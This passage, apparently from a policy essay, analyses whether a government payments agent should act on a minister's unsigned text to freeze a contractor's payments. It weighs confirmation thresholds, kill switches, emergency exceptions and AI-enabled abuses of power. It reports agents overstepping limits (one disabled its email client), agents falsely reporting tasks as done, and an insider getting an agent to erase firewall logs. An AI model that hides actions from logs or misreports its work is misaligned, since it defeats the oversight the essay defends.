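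The person approving cannot read a digest, so she depends on her device to show her the true details, and she has to look at them. South warns that people who face thousands of requests from agents will start approving them by reflex. A minister with 40 orders to sign may read only the first few carefully.

Blackburn and colleagues list other problems their design does not solve. An authorized person may believe a false story about an invoice, or approve it under threat. Two approvers may be working together to steal the money. The record of who holds which powers may be out of date, or an attacker may control an agent that holds a valid key. In each case the system could produce a complete set of correct signatures for a payment that should not have been made.

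*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The paper treats a request as authorized only if four conditions hold: it comes from the agent it names, it is the same request the system checked, the circumstances are the ones the system checked, and it satisfies the policy. The paper's method lets an agent prove this without revealing the underlying private information. But a valid proof shows only that the request satisfies the policy as encoded.

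The prototype can tie a proof to an agent and its plan, but it cannot show that the agent then did what it had proved it was allowed to do. It also cannot yet tie the proof to the circumstances, which can change between the check and the action. For example, the minister might sign the hold at 5:55, five minutes before the prime minister dismisses her, and the agent might act on it at 6:10. The signature would still be valid, and software could report both times exactly, but the ministry's lawyers would need to have decided before Friday whether an order survives the dismissal of the person who gave it.

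## Whether government AI should act on messages from personal channels

At 9:15 one evening, the AI agent that handles payments at a transport ministry receives a text from the minister's private number. It reads, "Freeze all payments to the bridge contractor and don't log this." The text carries no digital signature. The contractor's next payment, $2 million, is due to go out at 6:00 the next morning, and the agent's permissions allow it to stop the payment.

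The agent could obey once it is satisfied that the minister sent the text. It could refuse because the text came from outside the ministry's official channels. Or it could treat the text as a request, file it, and confirm it through an official channel before freezing anything. With this third option, it would take more care when a mistake would do more harm.

### What each answer has going for it

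Nobody seems to have published a defense of the first answer for government AI, so the case for it has to come from arguments for strong presidential control. The minister, unlike the agent, answers to parliament and the voters for what her ministry does. If she has the power to freeze the payments and the agent has confirmed that she sent the text, making her find a work laptop adds nothing to her authority and lets software delay a lawful decision. Most rules about channels also seem to penalize the official without voiding the order, so the ministry could freeze the payments tonight and address her use of a personal phone later.

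Refusing to act on anything sent through personal channels is simpler. An impostor can invent a lost laptop or a national emergency, but no excuse will work if the agent never acts on such messages. Officials would soon stop sending orders that way, which would also bring their orders back into the official record.

The closest thing to official support for this answer is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organizations require a cryptographic signature on authorized commands and deny access to any key missing from a trusted registry. An agent built this way would reject the minister's text. But it would presumably accept a properly signed order from the same phone, so a ban on personal channels would go further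 than the agencies' advice.

Several documents support asking first. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells federal departments to include a review step whenever an agent's action would change something in a system, for example by approving a request, spending money or updating a record. Actions are exempt if they have demonstrably low impact and staff can trivially reverse them. The five countries' security agencies want agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. Blackburn and colleagues, who sell a payment-approval system, propose sorting payments into three risk tiers using factors such as value, reversibility and the payee's history. Riskier payments would need a more recent check of the sender's authority.

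None of them discusses a minister's private phone, so applying their advice to one is an extension. The main advantage of doing so is that the ministry keeps the information in the text. The contractor may really be stealing, and an agent that simply rejects the message loses the warning.

### The same text from three senders

Suppose a thief has the minister's phone. If the agent obeys the text, it freezes the payments and keeps the freeze out of the log, so the ministry may not learn of it until the contractor calls about its money. If the agent refuses, it pays the contractor on time, but nobody finds out that a thief is impersonating the minister unless the agent reports the text. If the agent asks before acting, it alerts the duty officer, who reaches the minister on her official phone. By 9:40 the ministry knows about the theft and has removed the number from its directory.

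Now suppose the minister sent the text herself. The law lets her suspend a contractor's payments for 30 days if she suspects fraud, and auditors have just shown her some fake invoices. If the AI obeys immediately, it protects the money but leaves her with little to show a court if the contractor sues. If it refuses and she can't find an official device by 6:00, $2 million goes to a firm that may never give it back.

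An agent that asks first has almost nine hours to get an answer. No payment leaves before 6:00, so waiting the first few hours does no harm. How much harm waiting does depends on when something irreversible will happen, and an agent that runs the payment schedule can look that up.

In the third case, the minister again sends the message, but she is angry because the contractor criticized her on television, and the statute leaves suspensions to an independent contracts officer. An agent that obeys has identified her correctly but acts unlawfully. An agent that refuses because the message came from a personal account gets the right result, but its reason would no longer apply if she sent the same order from her ministry account the next morning. Asking her only whether she sent the text doesn't help, because she will say yes, so the agent has to ask the contracts officer, who holds the power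 to suspend.

In this third case, the minister has less power over the contract than the agent does, even though she is the most senior person in the building. Computer-security specialists would recognize the pattern as a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful system to do what they could not do directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an intruder who gains control of a procurement agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments while the logs look legitimate.

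The instruction not to log the freeze is easier to deal with, because the agent should log the freeze whoever sent the text. The Government of Canada wants every agent's actions fully logged in a system that the agent cannot change, so an agent at a ministry that followed this advice could not comply with the minister's request. The five countries' agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it. They describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group that is supposed to have this power. The minister's text also combines a plausible task with a request to hide it.

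She may have an innocent reason for secrecy, such as suspecting that someone in the ministry would warn the contractor. The ministry can address that concern by limiting who may read the entry.

### How sure the agent has to be

A simple calculation shows when acting at once is worth the risk. Let *p* be the chance that the order is false or unauthorized, *L* the harm from acting on such an order, *D* the harm from delaying a valid one, and *R* the harm from a missing record. Suppose that carrying out an order from a private phone without confirming it leaves no proper record, while confirming it first creates one and catches every bad order.

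Acting at once then costs *pL + R* on average, since the agent suffers the loss only when the order is bad but lacks a record either way. Confirming first costs *(1 − p)D*, because delay does harm only when the order is valid. Acting at once is better if:

*pL + R < (1 − p)D*

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives:

*p < (D − R) / (D + L)*

With illustrative values of *D* = 10, *L* = 990 and *R* = 5, the limit is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, so the agent should act at once only if fewer than one in 200 such orders would be bad. If the agent files the message itself, *R* falls to zero and the limit doubles to 1 percent. A minister who asks the agent not to log an order therefore weakens her case for having it act at once. If a missing record would do more harm than the delay, the limit is negative and the agent should always confirm.

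The limit is much looser for small requests. If the minister texts the agent to move tomorrow's meeting with the contractor, moving it wrongly might do 4 units of harm and delaying the move 1 unit. With the message on file, the limit is 1/5, or 20 percent, so the agent can reasonably move the meeting and tell both offices. Letting small requests through also reduces the workload of the people who confirm orders. The Canadian guide recommends that departments plan for these people's fatigue and budget for the staff needed for reviews.

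Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for a text from a minister's phone. The value of *p* also depends on whether the agent obeys such texts, because thieves who learn that it does have more reason to steal the phone. The number of false orders in a year when the agent ignored private texts would therefore be a poor guide to the number in the year after it started obeying them.

Confirmation also misses some bad orders. If it catches only half of them, waiting is less useful, and the 1 percent limit rises to about 2 percent. An office with a useless confirmation process would do better to fix it, for instance by asking the contracts officer as well as the minister, than to skip it, even though the calculation favors skipping it.

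The rule also adds up harms regardless of who bears them. A false freeze mostly hurts the contractor and its workers, while a delay mostly hurts the ministry, so an official choosing the numbers might sincerely set *L* too low.

The formula's worst omission is legality. Suppose the law requires the ministry to give the contractor written notice before a suspension takes effect. A suspension without notice is unlawful even if the agent is certain that the minister sent the text and delay would be expensive. The formula would treat the missing notice as one more drawback to weigh against speed, but a ministry has no right to make that trade. The agent therefore has to check first whether anyone may lawfully give this order in this form, and use the formula only to decide how long to wait for proof that the right person gave it.

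### What governments told their agencies in 2026

Several governments issued rules for AI agents in 2026. The Canadian guide, the five countries' guidance and Australia's new standard deal mainly with an agent's permissions and who is accountable for it, and none of them mentions texts from an official's own phone. An agency could follow all three and still have to decide for itself whether its agent should act on such a text from a minister.

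Canada's guide comes closest to addressing this in its advice on untrusted content, which tells departments to treat "external or user-provided text as data to analyze, not instructions to follow." The advice is meant to guard against commands hidden in documents. Under it, an agent that received the minister's text could report that someone wants a freeze, but could not freeze anything. The advice can't apply to every user's message, because agents would then never act on any request, so a department still has to decide whose messages count as instructions.

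The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum*, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on June 4, requires agencies to make a human accountable for their AI agents' decisions. It also recommends capturing inputs and outputs throughout an agent's work where record-keeping rules call for them. Those inputs would presumably include the minister's text.

The five countries' agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A ministry that followed this strictly would not have an agent that could freeze a contractor's payments, so the minister would have to text a person instead. That would avoid most of the problem, at least for now.

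A restriction on agents may not last, because agents that can do valuable work are tempting to use. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that governments should ban or severely limit agents: citizens would lose better services, regulators may need AI to supervise other AI, and rival countries may press ahead anyway. The first is the most relevant to a payments office. The paper takes no firm position on when a ban would be right. A ministry could sensibly let agents check invoices for years before letting one stop a payment.

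### Fewer people who can refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues worry more about agents replacing the staff who now carry out orders. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. Officials who break the law also risk prison or a lawsuit. Those risks would not deter an agent that acts only in its boss's interests, which they call an "AI henchman". It would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble.

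*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders whose AI workers were loyal to them personally would need much less cooperation from other people.

The argument also applies to abuses much smaller than a coup, such as freezing one contractor's payments. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect. The warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil-rights law. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the law covers only a "person" and the state may be immune.

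The pharmacist would have discovered the forgery by calling the doctor. A pharmacy agent could make the same check every time, including on nights when a tired pharmacist would skip it. Automation can strengthen or remove this safeguard, depending on how the agency designs the system.

Human staff have not reliably guarded against informal orders and private channels. After Trump tweeted about transgender troops, General Dunford waited for a proper order. But State Department technicians loosened a filter for Clinton's email, and Hegseth's staff connected his office to his personal phone.

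These examples weaken the claim that people will insist on proper form, but the chance that someone will refuse still has some value. A minister who wants 200 payment clerks to ignore the rules has to persuade or frighten many of them, and one may go to an auditor or a newspaper. If one AI agent does the work of all 200, whether it refuses may depend on a single setting, and anyone who can change that setting can remove every objection at once, perhaps without anyone noticing.

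The five countries' agencies recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges. A ministry would also need to limit what the people who run the agent can do. It could require two officials from different parts of the ministry to approve any change to the confirmation rule, and send the auditor a notice that neither official can block.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require government AI agents in high-stakes roles to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical reply, traces this proposal to ordinary agency law, which assumes that human agents have a duty to obey the law whatever their boss wants. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few scholars at the Cambridge workshop disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.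 That is a good reason to prevent illegal actions, since punishing an AI agent afterward would have little effect.

### Orders to stop

Doing nothing is not always safe, so an agent should not necessarily stop for anyone who asks. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says that authorized staff should be able to pause or stop an agent if risks emerge, and the Canadian guide calls for a "kill switch" outside the agent itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model not to use illegitimate means to prevent an "appropriate principal" from stopping an action or pausing the model.

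All of this is sensible, but it doesn't mean an agent should obey every message containing the word "stop". Anthropic limits the rule to an appropriate principal, and Australia limits it to authorized staff. The minister's text also asks the agent to stop a contractor's payment rather than its own work. Without that money, the contractor may be unable to pay its workers on Friday.

The formula can separate these cases. Suppose an agent is mistakenly sending penalty letters to thousands of drivers, and a text from an unknown number tells it to pause. Each hour of delay might cost 500, while pausing unnecessarily for an hour would cost 20 because the letters can wait. With the message on file, the limit is 500/520, or about 96 percent, compared with 1 percent in the earlier contractor example. The agent should therefore pause even if the text is probably a hoax.

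When stopping an agent could cause harm, an order to stop deserves the same suspicion as an order to pay. A thief who plans to move money might first text the fraud-monitoring agent to pause. A false order to stop an agent that pays pensions could leave thousands of people without rent money over a weekend.

The agent may also do more damage than anyone asked for. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that was pressured to protect a secret in its email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email client, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Other agents in the study reported finishing tasks they had not finished. After an order to freeze payments or stop an agent, somebody should check the payment system itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

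A reasonable compromise is to accept short pauses more easily than long ones. A text from a listed official's private phone could pause an agent's own outgoing letters for an hour and alert the team that runs the agent. The pause would then lapse unless someone confirmed it through an official channel. The same phone could not renew it, because otherwise someone who stole the phone could send a new text every hour and keep the letters paused all night.

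Canada's guide gives an example of how little disruption a stop can cause when staff prepare for it. A customer-service agent that should only draft replies begins closing cases during a busy period. It pauses automatically and alerts the team, and employees have a one-click stop button and a tested way to reopen the cases. Reopening a case puts the client back in line, but a missed payroll is much harder to repair, so stopping a contractor's payments should require more proof than stopping the agent that handles them.

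### Emergencies and broken systems

The best objection to waiting is that in a disaster, delay can do more harm than a false payment. Suppose the minister is in a flooded town where the ministry's network is down, and she texts the agent from her own phone to pay a supplier $200,000 for pump fuel. If delay would cost $2 million and a false payment would cost $200,000, the agent should pay even if the sender's identity is in serious doubt, as long as the chance that the message is fake is below about 91 percent.

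Anyone can type the word "emergency", so an agent that relies on the message to judge how much harm a delay would cause can be misled by an impostor. The agent should judge this from sources the sender does not control, such as river gauges or the national flood warning. If the gauges show that the river is low, the agent would have good reason to call the duty officer.

The five countries' agencies recommend that the people who design or run a system, rather than the agent, decide when it needs human approval. The ministry should therefore set an emergency exception before the flood. It could list a few actions that the agent may take on an unconfirmed text, such as buying up to $200,000 of fuel from approved suppliers while an official flood warning is in force. Each use would trigger a review the next day. The list would not include freezing a contractor's payments, since nothing in the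 text suggests that anyone's safety depends on it.

The Pentagon's rule on outside messaging apps requires both a critical need and the lack of a workable official channel. Any exception that lets an agent act on messages from personal channels should require both too. The agent can check part of this by testing whether the ministry's email and phones work. If they do, the minister is probably using her own phone for convenience.

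When one official system fails, another is often still available. The minister can call the duty officer, who checks that it is really her and enters the order from his own account, so a second person's name is also on the decision. A small agency can't afford a round-the-clock communicator like the one Hegseth had, but it could arrange for a neighboring agency to take such calls at night.

If nobody has answered the agent by 5:55 on Wednesday morning, it has to release the contractor's payment or hold it without confirmation. If the contract allows payment at any time that day, the ministry could give the agent standing permission to move the payment to the afternoon, which would protect the money for a few more hours without breaching the contract. If 6:00 is a firm deadline, the agent should probably pay, because the ministry owes the money and the only reason to withhold it is an unsigned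 text.

### Whoever runs the official channel

Confirmation gives power to the people who provide it. A senior civil servant who dislikes the minister's policy could be slow to answer the agent's questions. An administrator could remove the minister's key from the registry on the day of an important decision and call it a mistake. Defenders of strong political control are right to worry about this, because unelected people run the official channel, even though it belongs to the office.

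Giving the agent to the minister personally would solve this, but only by removing every check on her. It would be better to make obstruction visible and give her a way around it. The log could show her when the agent asked for confirmation, who received the question and how long they took to answer. If the duty officer did not answer within 30 minutes, the question could go to a second person outside his chain of command. The Canadian guide already calls for a documented escalation path for each agent and a designated delegate to cover absences.

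None of this helps if the minister or her allies control everyone on the list. A government that has replaced the contracts officer, the auditor and the administrators with loyalists can confirm any order through official channels. An agent can't fix that by being stricter about personal phones, but it can leave a record of who confirmed what, provided the log is kept where those people can't reach it.

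### Overruling an elected minister

Asking the minister to confirm an order does not overrule her, and if she has the power to give it, the agent should do what she says once she answers. But the delay can still amount to a veto if the chance to act passes in the meantime. This is another reason for the ministry to measure the harm from delays honestly and keep somebody on duty.

An agent that refuses an order as illegal goes much further. Even if it is right about a statute, it doesn't have a judge's authority to settle what the statute means. Current models are capable enough at law to make such refusals tempting. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, and newer models are stronger.

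Workshop participants said designers would have to choose whether an agent reads a law literally or according to its purpose, and the agent would then apply that choice automatically on a large scale. They also said people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. An agent that refused every order with a filing error would make the ministry unworkable, and staff would soon find a way around it. The report also warns that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. A payments agent that wrongly refused to freeze a fraudster's money would make a similar but less harmful mistake.

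So the agent should refuse outright only when the ministry's lawyers have already settled the question, as when a statute plainly puts the contracts officer in charge of suspensions. If the law is unclear, the agent should pass the order to a lawyer and explain its concerns. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline, as a conscientious objector, to take part in work it finds morally abhorrent, but not to lie or sabotage it. A ministry's agent should behave the same way and tell the minister that it has not frozen the payments, so that she can take the order to someone else.

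The British government's procedure for written directions could be a model for handling disagreements about judgment. When a department's top civil servant thinks a minister's spending plan is, for example, poor value for money, she can ask the minister for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the civil servant has to carry out the plan, and the department normally publishes the direction. An agent could likewise report that the contractor seems to have done nothing wrong and ask the minister to confirm in writing that she wants the freeze anyway. If the decision is legally hers and she confirms it, the agent should freeze the payments and keep her confirmation where the contractor's lawyers can ask for it.
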